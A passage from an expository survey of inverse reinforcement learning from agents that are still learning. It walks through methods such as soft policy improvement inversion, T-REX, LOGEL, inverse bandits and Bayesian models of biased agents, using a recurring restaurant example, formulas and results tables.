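Every recovered total is 1.567 below the true one, so the outings keep their ranking and the distances between them.

An observer who mistook her for a settled Boltzmann-rational agent would leave out the divergence and infer that the bad market stall is 0.108 worse than the harbour, although she values them equally. This error arises because she decided how often to visit the market before she had improved her choice of stall, and the divergence corrects for it.

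The observer cannot determine the shaping, however many improvements they watch. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping the reward does not change any soft policy improvement. For this kind of learner, two rewards that lead to the same final behaviour also lead to the same behaviour during learning. The observer therefore learns exactly as much about the reward from one improvement as from a settled Boltzmann policy. If the reward is known to depend only on the state and each action's outcome is certain, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant.

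The stronger assumption is still useful because it lets the inversion separate the reward from later consequences, starting with the first change in the learner's behaviour. By contrast, the estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply to a noisy learner recovers only action values, and only once her beliefs are close to the truth.

Jacq and colleagues checked the formula on a small grid, where a learner moving at random scored −19.7. One soft policy improvement raised its score to 0.72. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. This confirms the mathematics, but the learner followed the assumed rule exactly, which no person would do.

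### From a record of actions to a reward

An observer normally sees actions and has to estimate the policies behind them. Jacq and colleagues assume the recorded actions come in batches, each produced by one policy. For each batch, the observer finds the policy that makes those actions most likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic. The observer then estimates the divergence between each policy and the next.

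Each pair of neighbouring batches now gives its own version of the reward, shaped in its own way. The observer looks for one reward r that fits them all, allowing a separate shaping function fₖ for each improvement k:

r̄ₖ(s, a, s′) ≈ r(s, a) + fₖ(s) − γfₖ(s′).

In large environments, this search can end in a reward that makes no sense outside the recorded states. Jacq and colleagues therefore start the search from the logarithm of the action probabilities in the last batch. If the learner had already settled, the divergence would be zero and an observer would infer this reward, up to scale. They then use the earlier batches to correct it.

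The method was tested on the grid with four kinds of learner, only one of which used soft policy improvement. The observer saw 1,000 state–action pairs from each policy and assumed an α of 0.7, although the soft learners used 0.3.

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
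| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners and slightly worse than the Q-learner, though scores in that case varied by about 0.8 between runs. The method therefore seems fairly robust to a wrong model of the learner, at least on a small grid. But the observer never reached 5.68, even with the learner that followed the assumed rule. Estimating policies from samples, together with using the wrong α, lowered the score by about a point.

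Jacq and colleagues then used simulated robots, with a learner trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience under a fixed policy before each update. The observer recovered a reward from a series of these batches, copied the learner's last policy, and trained it for another two million steps on the recovered reward. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer reached 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and 1.53 with a four-legged robot called Ant.

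With a one-legged robot called Hopper, the observer scored −0.99. It started from a copy of the learner's last policy but ended up performing far worse than the learner's first. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent falls early in training caused this. A fallen robot stays down, so the record contains many time steps on the ground, and the observer may have inferred that the learner wanted to lie there. They did not test this explanation.

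The three successes are less impressive than they look because the learner had stopped early, which left plenty of room for improvement. Jacq and colleagues also compare their scores with scores for standard IRL methods taken from other papers, which were mostly near 1. The standard methods had near-optimal experts to imitate, so one would expect them to score close to 1.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies a related calculation to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward for a token is its log-probability under a model trained on demonstrations, minus its log-probability under a reference model. If the reference is an earlier checkpoint from the same training, a token's reward is high when later training made it more likely. The subtraction also keeps the total rewards within a narrower range, which makes further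 training more stable. As with soft policy improvement, shaping the underlying reward would not change the policy.

### Assuming only that later is better

Soft policy improvement is a precise rule, and few learners will follow it. An observer may be willing to assume only that the learner's later attempts are better than her earlier ones. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed a method called T-REX that can use this assumption. It takes a set of attempts ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward under which the better attempts have higher totals. If attempt j ranks above attempt i, the method tries to make

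exp(Rⱼ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

as close to 1 as possible, where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two attempts. The observer needs to see only the states, not the actions.

A ranking rules out the zero reward, which would make all attempts equally good. It can show which option someone prefers, but it reveals little about how strong the preference is. Suppose the newcomer has three noodle dinners in one week and six in a later week, and the noodle bar is worth d more than the grill. The totals then differ by 3d. The formula gives the later week a 65% chance of being the better one if d = 0.2 and a 95% chance if d = 1, so a larger d always fits better. The estimate of d would keep growing unless some pairs were in the wrong order or the training had an arbitrary limit.

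Most of Brown and colleagues' experiments used rankings based on the true reward. In one test, PPO trained robots to move forward, and the researchers instead ranked the robots' attempts by when they occurred in training. They gave the method only the worst attempts, then measured how far a robot travelled after learning from the inferred reward.

| Robot and attempts used | Best attempt shown | Ranked by true reward | Ranked by time |
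|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking the attempts by time produced a robot that went further than the best attempt in seven of the eight cases, and this ranking did better than the true one in four. The method worked on Hopper, where the inversion by Jacq and colleagues had failed. With 40 attempts by Ant, it failed under both rankings. Brown and colleagues found that the inferred reward matched the true one less closely for Ant than for the other robots, so the order of the attempts was not the main problem.

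If a learner sometimes gets worse, ranking its demonstrations by date will put some pairs in the wrong order. In a separate test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues shuffled the true ranking and found that the method still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. A robot trained by PPO may well stay within that limit, but it is harder to say whether a person would. Brown and colleagues used recordings of novices playing video games, but ranked them by score, not by date.

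Ranking by time can also lead the observer to infer that the learner wants anything that increased while she was learning. If the newcomer arrives in summer and eats more soup as the weather gets colder, the observer may conclude that she has been learning to like soup. An accurate ranking doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. In the video game Pong, where the ranking was correct, the inferred reward favoured long, close games, presumably because the better attempts shown had lasted longer.

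### Learners who climb a gradient

People often get worse at something before they get better, for example while changing their grip on a tennis racket. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi and colleagues therefore make an assumption about the direction in which the learner moves, not about whether she succeeds. They describe her policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ, called parameters. At each step she changes them in the direction that would increase her expected total reward J fastest:

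θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ ∇J(θₜ).

Here ∇J is the gradient, which gives how much J would rise for a small change in each parameter, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales the step. If she takes too large a step, she may overshoot and do worse, but the step's direction still shows what she was trying to increase.

They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from the kerb, and fuel used. The observer has to find the weights ω. Let ψ(θ) be the discounted total of each feature that the learner can expect under her policy. Then J = ω · ψ(θ), so the gradient is ∇ψ(θ) ω, where ∇ψ is a table showing how each feature total responds to each parameter. If Δₜ is the change in the parameters at step t, the observer chooses the weights that minimize

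Σ ‖Δₜ − ηₜ ∇ψₜ ω‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points, and it has an exact solution:

ω̂ = (Σ ηₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ ∇ψₜ)⁻¹ Σ ηₜ ∇ψₜᵀ Δₜ.

In the restaurant problem, the newcomer chooses the noodle bar with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and a dinner there is worth ω more than one at the grill. Her expected reward rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p)ω. If she starts at p = 0.5, with ω = 0.2 and a learning rate of 1, one gradient step raises θ by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The observer divides 0.05 by 0.25 to recover ω = 0.2.

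The solution is unique only if the features affect her behaviour in different ways. For example, the observer could not find separate values for the noodle bar and the grill, because raising both would leave the gradient unchanged. Shaping also leaves the gradient unchanged, because it changes the expected total equally for every policy. When there is no unique solution, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty on large weights. This picks one of the candidates but gives no reason to think it is the true one.

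### Unknown learning rates and limited data

An observer who sees only actions doesn't know the parameters or the learning rates. LOGEL, an algorithm by Ramponi and colleagues, first estimates the parameters by fitting a policy to each batch of behaviour. It then starts from a guess at the reward weights, finds the learning rates that fit them best, uses those rates to improve the weights, and repeats these two steps until neither the rates nor the weights change. Doubling all the weights and halving all the learning rates would produce the same steps, so the observer can find only the ratios between the weights. Those ratios are enough to choose the best policy, but not to compare how strongly two people feel.

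Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the weights when the observer has to estimate ∇ψ from n recorded attempts per policy. With high probability, the error over m learning steps is at most of the order of

(M/λ) √(dq/n) × (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq)),

where d is the number of policy parameters, q is the number of features, and M is a limit on the size of ∇ψ. The quantity λ is small when the observed steps contain little information about some combination of features. Recording four times as many attempts per policy halves the bound. Watching more steps shrinks only the first term in the brackets. With 10 parameters and 5 features, going from one step to infinitely many would reduce the brackets from about 9.0 to 7.1 if λ stayed the same.

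The bound seems too pessimistic about this. Ramponi and colleagues tested the method on a grid with five kinds of square, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. With enough recorded attempts, the observer found the weights from a single learning step. With only five attempts per policy, the observer had to watch several steps to get a good estimate.

They also compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues on four learners. LOGEL recovered a good reward from all of them, including three that did not follow a gradient. The earlier method failed on the learner that did follow a gradient and needed more steps than LOGEL on two of the others.

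On simulated robots, LOGEL found useful rewards for both Hopper and the reaching arm, although an agent trained on the arm reward learned slowly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on Hopper again. T-REX, which ranked the attempts by time, succeeded on Hopper but failed on the arm.

This comparison favours LOGEL, because Ramponi and colleagues chose its features by hand. For Hopper they chose only two, the distance the robot had just moved and the effort it used. The task is to move forward quickly without falling, so these features already captured most of the reward, while the other two methods had to train a neural network to learn it. Hand-picked features would also have kept the observer from concluding that the robot was rewarded for lying on the ground. So we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement on Hopper came from the gradient assumption.

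### Why a settled learner reveals nothing to this method

Once a learner reaches the best policy, her gradient is zero and her policy stops changing. The observer's equation becomes 0 = η∇ψω, and its least-squares solution is ω = 0, a reward that fits any behaviour. The formula for the learning rate also fails, because it divides by the size of the gradient.

The learner's steps become weaker evidence of her preference while she is still learning. When the newcomer goes to the noodle bar on 99% of her evenings, p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, and her next step in θ is about 0.002. If the observer misjudges that step by 0.01, the estimated preference will be wrong by about 1, five times the preference itself. The same mistake at p = 0.5 would shift the estimate by only 0.04. If the observer has both steps, least squares gives the one at p = 0.5 more than 600 times as much weight.

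Some earlier IRL methods assume that the agent is an expert and look for non-zero reward weights that make the gradient zero, so that she has no reason to change her policy. This can rule out many rewards when the policy is a compromise between features, as when a driver holds a steady speed because going faster would use too much fuel. But the observer has to be sure that the driver has finished learning. The gradient would also be zero for someone who stopped at a mediocre policy because every small change made things worse.

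### Learners who change after every attempt

The methods of Jacq and of Ramponi both use batches of behaviour from a fixed policy. But a person may change a little after every attempt, which leaves only one example of each policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) treat several attempts in a row as if they came from the same policy, a method they call bundle behaviour cloning. The observer sees only states and actions. The reward can be any function that a neural network can represent, so features don't have to be picked by hand.

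They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a simple gradient method, in the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηγᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) ∇ln π(aₜ | sₜ).

After each action, the learner makes that action more likely if it led to a positive reward and less likely if it led to a negative one, in proportion to the reward's size. The observer fits a policy to each bundle and then trains a network to predict the rewards that would explain the change in the policy's parameters from one bundle to the next. The observer must know the learning rate, which must be small.

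The size of the bundles involves a compromise. A larger bundle contains more data, but the policies in it differ more. If B is the number of attempts in a bundle, T is the number of actions in each, and ε is the most that the policy can change between attempts, the expected squared error in the estimated policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where |Π| is the number of policies the observer considers and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term falls as the bundle grows, and the other two rise. This guarantee is very weak for the values in the experiment, where γ = 0.999 and B = 15. The first term is then about 56,000ε. Since the squared error can't be more than 1 anyway, the bound means something only if the policy changes by less than about 0.00002 per attempt.

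The method worked much better than the bound suggests. On a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties elsewhere, Sivakumar and colleagues trained a new agent on the recovered reward. It earned an average of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The first 750 of the learner's 5,000 attempts were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for the squares the learner rarely visited.

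The observer also has to guess the form of the learner's policy. The learner's policy was a small neural network with 16 hidden units. Assuming 8 or 24 units made no difference, but assuming 32 reduced the average reward to 46.9. No one knows what form of policy describes a person choosing a restaurant, so this could be a serious problem outside simulations.

In principle, following individual updates could also help with shaping. A single REINFORCE step depends on the reward the learner happened to receive, which shaping changes even when the long-run average direction of the updates stays the same. Sivakumar and colleagues did not look into this. They rescaled the recovered rewards before comparing them with the true ones, and bundling updates together obscures the individual steps.

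### When tastes change too

All these methods assume that the reward stays the same while behaviour changes. If the newcomer grows tired of the grill, an observer using them will treat the change as an improvement and infer that she never liked it much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses learners who follow a gradient while the reward jumps from time to time. Neither the learners nor the observer knows when the jumps happen. The observer corrects the estimate in steps of a constant size. If the steps shrank over time, as they do in many statistical methods, the estimate would become steadier but respond ever more slowly to a change in the reward. With constant steps, the estimate keeps adapting but never settles completely.

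### Recovering what the learner believes

The inversion by Jacq and colleagues also assumes that the learner evaluates her old policy correctly, so a false belief about the noodle bar would lead it to infer a low reward. One response is to infer her beliefs. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) took a step in this direction by aiming to describe how behaviour evolves, whereas earlier methods looked for one fixed reward.

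Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover the learner's beliefs at each stage of a bandit problem. They have in mind learners like those who use Thompson sampling. Every evening, such a newcomer would imagine a plausible value for each restaurant and go to the one with the higher value. She therefore picks each restaurant with the probability that she thinks it is the best. This probability has no simple formula that an observer could invert, so Petriconi and colleagues use an approximation that does:

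q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ)/σ(a)).

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing option a, μ(a) is her estimate of its average reward, and σ(a) is her uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two restaurants, N and G, inverting the formula gives

μ(N) − μ(G) = σ(N) v⁻¹(q(N)) − σ(G) v⁻¹(q(G)).

The observer can calculate her uncertainty from how often she has tried each place, without seeing any rewards, but has to know how uncertain she was at the start and how much dinners vary.

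Suppose v is the bell curve's cumulative distribution, she goes to the noodle bar 84% of the time, and her uncertainty is 0.1 for the noodle bar and 0.2 for the grill. This implies she believes the noodle bar is better by 0.3. If she still goes there 84% of the time when both uncertainties have fallen to a tenth of their original values, she believes it is better by only 0.03. The Boltzmann formula with a fixed β would give the same answer in both cases because it ignores her uncertainty, so an observer using it could mistake exploration for indifference.

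This method also works less well as the learner settles on one option. With the original uncertainties, a share of 99.9% for the noodle bar would imply a difference of 0.93, and 99.99% would imply 1.12. To tell these shares apart, the observer would need thousands of evenings with her policy unchanged. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which she picked something other than her overall favourite and both options had a reasonable chance of being chosen.

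Even then, an observer can't work out a probability from a single choice. One suggestion is to watch learners who update their beliefs only after a batch of choices, so that the observer can count how often each option came up. Simulations with four options used batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. Batches this large would suit a company's software better than a person choosing what to eat. Larger batches give better estimates of the probabilities, but the learner updates her beliefs less often.

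Petriconi and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling and two other exploration rules, giving the observer the exact choice probabilities. They kept only rounds in which both options had at least a 40% chance of being chosen. As the learners settled, the average error on these rounds levelled off, while the share of rounds that qualified fell towards zero. Their overall measure multiplies the error by this share, so it kept improving even when the observer had almost no rounds left to learn from.

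## Inferring the reward from when exploration stops

The longer the newcomer takes to give up on the grill, the closer the two restaurants probably are in quality. Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a method. In their *inverse bandit* problem, an observer sees all of one learner's choices, from the first round to the last, but none of the rewards, and has to estimate the average reward of every option. Choices don't reveal the overall level of reward, so the researchers tell the observer the best option's average reward, but not which option it is. Without that number, the observer can still estimate the suboptimality gaps, which are how far each option's average reward falls below the best one's. Ranking the options would be easier, since a sensible learner chooses the better ones more often.

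This method needs only a single record, unlike most methods that compare successive policies, but the observer must know how the learner decides when to stop exploring.

### Why better learners are harder to read

A learner has to try an option to find out how good it is, and a good learner tries bad options as little as possible. Guo and colleagues prove that this limits what any observer can infer. Let n be the expected number of times the learner chooses some option other than the best. The observer's expected error about that option's average reward is at least

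(1/16) × min(1, 1/√n),

either for the true rewards or for a slightly different set of rewards. The theorem covers rewards of 0 or 1 whose averages lie between 0.25 and 0.75. It holds for every learning algorithm and every method of estimation, even if the observer knows the algorithm.

The proof compares two towns that differ only in the quality of the grill, by about 0.3/√n, where n is the number of times the newcomer eats there. If she eats there 100 times, the difference is 0.03. Dinners vary so much that 100 of them cannot reliably show her which town she is in. She therefore behaves much the same in both, and the observer must be wrong in at least one. The same limit applies to an observer who also sees her rewards, because 100 dinners are too few for anyone to tell the towns apart reliably.

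With two options, a learner with less regret has tried the worse one less often, and so leaves the observer with less evidence. Four times as many visits halve the observer's minimum error. Suppose one woman goes to the grill 400 times before giving it up, and another goes only 100 times. The second woman loses a quarter as much reward, but the observer's minimum error is twice as large for her.

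Under the best bandit algorithms, the number of times the learner chooses an inferior option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. The limit on the error then shrinks like 1/√ln T, so going from 10,000 rounds to 10,000 trillion would only halve it. Petriconi and colleagues point out that the error can shrink much faster, like a power of T, only if the learner explores more than she needs to, and she would then earn less reward.

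### Learners who rule options out

For two families of learners, Guo and colleagues found estimators that come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The simpler family uses *successive elimination*. The learner tries all the remaining options in turn and keeps an average of the rewards from each. After t tries of each option, she allows each average a margin of error of

C(t) = √(2 ln T / t),

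where T is the total number of rounds she is planning for. When an option's average is at least 2C(t) below the highest one, she drops it for good.

Suppose T is 10,000 and she drops the grill after 200 visits. She kept going after the 199th visit, so the difference between her averages was then less than 2C(199), or 0.608. She stopped after the 200th, so it was at least 2C(200), or 0.607. One more dinner at each restaurant can hardly change the averages, so the observer knows that difference almost exactly without seeing any rewards.

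The estimated gap is therefore 2C(t), which is 0.61 for an option she drops after 200 visits and 0.30 for one she drops after 800.

The main remaining error is the learner's own. Even if dinners vary as much as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, the difference between two averages of 200 dinners has a typical error of about 0.05. For 800 dinners it is 0.025. This is about 8% of the estimated gap in both cases, because a smaller gap takes longer to detect and leaves more evidence behind. An option is also more likely to drop out after an unlucky run, which can exaggerate its gap. Allowing for all this, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most a constant times

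√(ln(n√K) / n),

where K is the number of options. Someone who saw every reward and averaged them would have an error of the order of 1/√n, so the observer loses little by not seeing the rewards.

However, the method requires far more visits than a diner could be expected to make. If the restaurants are worth 0.8 and 0.6, as before, the newcomer would go to each about 1,840 times before ruling out the grill, which would take ten years. The error guarantee for this gap applies only if she is planning for at least 15,400 evenings, or 42 years. Software that makes thousands of choices a day is a more plausible subject.

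### Learners who keep checking

The second family uses *upper confidence bounds* (UCB), and a learner of this kind never rules out an option. She adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) to each option's average, where n is now the number of times she has tried that option, and picks the option with the highest total. A rarely tried option has a large bonus, so she goes back to it from time to time.

The observer looks for her last visit to the grill that came before another evening at the noodle bar. When she chose the grill, its total was at least as high as the noodle bar's. When she went back to noodles, the noodle bar's total was at least as high as the grill's. The totals must have been nearly equal around then, so the difference between her averages was close to the difference between the bonuses:

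estimated gap = √(2 ln T / n_grill) − √(2 ln T / n_noodle).

Suppose T is 10,000 and by that evening she had been to the grill 300 times and to the noodle bar 9,600 times. The bonuses are 0.248 and 0.044, so the estimated gap is 0.204. Successive elimination would have needed about six times as many visits to the grill to detect a gap this large. She has therefore lost much less reward, but the observer's estimate is less precise, with a typical error of up to 0.03 compared with less than 0.02 for successive elimination.

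### Why the observer needs to know the algorithm

Both estimators use the exact formula the learner uses to decide what to do next. An observer would prefer to assume only that she learns well, but Guo and colleagues show that two ways of relying on this weaker assumption fail.

The end of exploration is not always informative. The careful woman with the fixed trial period used a method called *explore-then-commit*, and her low regret revealed only which restaurant she preferred. In the version that Guo and colleagues discuss, the trial takes about T^(2/3) of T rounds, or 464 out of 10,000. The observer needs a learner who explores, and who stops exploring an option sooner when it is worse.

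The other is to use only the number of times the learner chose each option. Under many good algorithms, this number, n, is roughly a constant times ln T divided by the square of the gap. That suggests estimating the gap as C₀√(ln T / n), with the same constant C₀ for every option. But the right constant depends on the algorithm. If the newcomer went to the grill 300 times in 10,000 evenings, the estimated gap is about 0.50 if she was using successive elimination and 0.20 if she was using UCB. A longer record does not reduce the error, because n grows in proportion to ln T. With successive elimination, the number of visits is all the observer needs, but only because the observer knows how wide the learner's margins are.

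An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not the width of the margins can still infer the ratios between the gaps. Doubling every margin doubles every estimated gap, so a restaurant that she drops after 200 visits is always twice as far below the best as one that she drops after 800. The observer can therefore infer that she would be indifferent between a guaranteed dinner at the better of these two and a coin toss between her favourite and the worse one. But the observer cannot tell whether either is worth avoiding, because the gaps could be 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.06 and 0.03.

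Guo and colleagues argue that an observer may well know the algorithm when software runs a series of experiments, since UCB is a standard choice there. Assuming a known algorithm is much harder to defend for people, who often randomize their choices. Guo and colleagues leave randomized learners as an open problem, and Petriconi and colleagues' method for them recovers only the learners' beliefs.

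### Simulations, batteries and genes

Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated learners who followed the assumed algorithm exactly. The main test had two options with average rewards of 1 and 0.5, and individual rewards had a standard deviation of 1. A setting called α widened the learner's margins, so her regret grew roughly like T^α. Over records of 500 to 5,000 rounds, the observer's error was smaller with α = 0.25 than with α = 0.15. When the researchers plotted mean squared error against regret, the results for both settings fell on the same line, and doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. With four options, worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the observer's estimates were least accurate for the worst options because the learner had tried them least.

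Guo and colleagues also used data on 224 protocols for charging batteries. Each protocol is an option, and its reward is the average number of charging cycles a battery lasts. A laboratory looking for the best protocol would leave a record of which ones it tried, and the observer has to estimate the rewards of all the protocols from that record. They simulated the search with UCB, drawing lifetimes from distributions they had fitted to a mixture of real measurements and physical simulations. Average lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 cycles in the low-temperature regime and from 573 to 1,208 in the high-temperature one.

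In the high-temperature regime, with 20 protocols and 250 runs, the estimates improved as the record grew longer. One protocol gave similar lifetimes in both regimes, about 970 cycles at high temperature and 940 at low temperature. The observer could estimate its lifetime more accurately in the low-temperature regime, where it was close to the best and the learner kept trying it. In the high-temperature regime, the best protocols gave lifetimes over 200 cycles longer, so the learner stopped trying it sooner.

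Another test covered a large set of protocols and used a learner with very little extra exploration. The errors fell for all the protocols as the record grew from 25,000 to 70,000 trials. A laboratory is very unlikely to test that many batteries. It would also normally record the lifetimes along with its choices, so the method would mostly help an outsider, such as a competitor who could see which protocols the laboratory tried but not the results.

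The last data set came from a search for fruit-fly genes that help the influenza virus replicate. It contained 12,979 genes, from which the researchers drew sets of 100, 200 and 400. They followed the estimate for one gene in all three sets and found that the estimate's accuracy depended very little on how many other genes the learner could choose from.

### Options that have features in common

So far, a dinner at one restaurant has provided no information about any other. In a *linear bandit*, each option has d features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. For restaurants, the features might be price, spiciness and distance. In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Guha, James and colleagues (2024) aim to recover the weights from a single record of choices. An observer who knows the weights can predict how much the learner would enjoy a restaurant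 she has never visited.

Counting visits no longer works here, because a low count may reflect what the newcomer learned at other restaurants. After several disappointing dinners at expensive restaurants, she may give up on another expensive one that she has visited once or not at all.

Guha and colleagues therefore rely on *phased elimination*, in which the learner works in phases with a tolerance that starts at 1/2 and halves with each phase. In each phase, she spreads her choices over the remaining options to learn as much as possible about the weights. She then estimates the weights from that phase's rewards and drops every option whose predicted reward is more than twice the tolerance below the best. If her predictions are accurate, an option she drops in the fifth phase, when the tolerance is 1/32, is more than 1/16 below the best but at most 1/8 below, because it survived the fourth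 phase.

The observer uses the options that the learner drops in the last phase, since these have the narrowest range of possible rewards. It picks d of them whose features differ from those of the best option in d different directions. Each gives an approximate equation for the weights, and the observer solves these equations together by least squares. The features must be far enough apart, because an error in the reward causes a larger error in the weights when the features hardly differ.

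Guha and colleagues describe this with a number ω, which is larger when one can move further from the best option's features without losing much reward. The error in the weights is at most of the order of T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), which is T^(−1/4) when ω is 2 and approaches T^(−1/2) as ω grows. They also prove that no observer can get the error below the order of √(d/T), apart from logarithmic factors. These errors shrink much faster than those for an efficient learner with a few unrelated options, because the learner here can keep trying many options that are nearly as good as the best while losing little reward, and all of them depend on the same weights.

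The simulations used 4,000 options on the surface of a sphere or of one of two related shapes. On a sphere ω is 2, so the guarantee is only that a record four times as long will reduce the error by about 30%. In the simulations, with six to eight features, a record that long reduced the error by almost half.

They also simulated recommendation systems that were learning users' tastes from MovieLens film ratings and Amazon reviews of digital music. The observer saw which items the system chose for a user and tried to infer that user's weights. The errors below are relative to the size of the true weights, so guessing zero for every weight would give an error of 1.

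| Options | Features | Observer's error | Learner's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Sphere | 8 | 0.281 | 1.136 |
| MovieLens | 2 | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens | 8 | 0.503 | 0.463 |
| Amazon music | 2 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Amazon music | 8 | 0.396 | 0.595 |

With eight features, the observer did better than the learner in two of the three cases, but on the sphere the learner's estimate was worse than guessing zero. The learner based its final estimate only on rewards from the last phase, when the remaining options were probably too similar to determine all eight weights. For the recommendation systems, the observer's errors were 0.4 to 0.5, so its estimates would give only a rough idea of someone's taste.

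The observer also has to know which options remained in each phase and which option was best. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only one algorithm and depends on having closely spaced, suitably arranged options. They add that phased elimination is less popular in practice than linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling.

### When the later choices are enough

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to the inverse problem than to the design of bandit algorithms. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) take the opposite approach to Guo and colleagues by discarding the exploration. They study learners whose options change from round to round, and the reward is again a weighted sum of features.

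Settled behaviour is much more informative when the options vary. Suppose restaurants offer different discounts every evening, and the newcomer already knows what she likes. By watching which discounts she walks further for, the observer can work out how much distance matters to her compared with price. If the options were fixed, her choices while she was still learning would be the only evidence of how much more she likes one option than another, and discarding them would lose that evidence.

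Kong and colleagues discard the first part of the record and look for the weights that reproduce as many of the remaining choices as possible. If L rounds remain, K is the number of options, and the learner still errs with probability at most η in each of them, the expected loss from following the inferred weights is at most of the order of

√(d ln K ln L / L) / (1 − 2η).

Discarding more rounds lowers η but also lowers L. If the learner still errs a quarter of the time, the bound is twice what it would be for a perfect learner. If she errs 5% of the time, it is only 11% higher, so there is little to gain from discarding more rounds.

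The researchers tested this with 50 features, 200 options and up to 10,000 rounds. An observer who used the whole record estimated the weights less accurately than the learner did. With the best cut-off, the observer's error was about the same as the learner's, but the researchers found that cut-off by trying many and keeping the most accurate, which a real observer could not do. A fixed rule of discarding the first N^0.9 of N rounds, or about 4,000 out of 10,000, gave poor estimates for short records but was nearly as accurate as the best cut-off for long ones. The proof that the observer's error shrinks as fast as the learner's assumes that the best option always beats the others by some minimum amount. The simulated options were random and could be almost equally good, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

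As with LOGEL, the observer can find only the relative sizes of the weights, so Kong and colleagues measure only their direction. *IBCB* (2024) uses the whole history, including the early choices, of a learner who updates her policy only after each batch.

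## Inferring the agent's beliefs and biases together with its preferences

Suppose the newcomer walks across town to the noodle bar, finds it closed, and eats at a café nearby. An observer who records only where she eats will conclude that she likes the café. On another evening she sets out for the café, smells fresh donuts on the way, and stops for those instead. She made the first trip because she falsely believed the noodle bar was open, and she missed the café on the second because of a weakness in how she plans. If such errors recur, an observer who treats them as random will misread her tastes.

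Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer could accurately predict this person's next cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. They therefore treat each action as the result of what a person wants, what she believes and how she plans, and infer all three at once.

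### Five unknowns instead of one

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by a list of five things:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α).

The utility function U is the same as the reward function. The distribution p(s) gives the agent's beliefs about the world, such as which restaurants are open. Y is the agent's type, which specifies whether she discounts later rewards and whether she knows that she does. k sets how steeply she discounts, and α is the noise parameter, which corresponds to β in the Boltzmann formula.

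She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule when she makes an observation o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(o | s) p(s).

If she is 90% sure the noodle bar is open and then sees dark windows, which she would expect 10% of the time at an open restaurant and 80% of the time at a closed one, her confidence falls to 53%. She values the walk there by averaging over the two possibilities.

She discounts *hyperbolically*, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which she values at $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which she values at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which she values at $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. An agent who multiplies a reward by a constant factor γ for each day of delay never reverses a choice like this.

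What she does about these reversals depends on her type. The value of an action a at delay d is

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)],

where a′ is what she expects to do next. A *naive* planner expects to choose a′ as she would from today's distance, with delay d + 1. A *sophisticated* planner knows that the delay will feel like zero when the moment comes, and predicts her choice accordingly.

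### Two walks to a café

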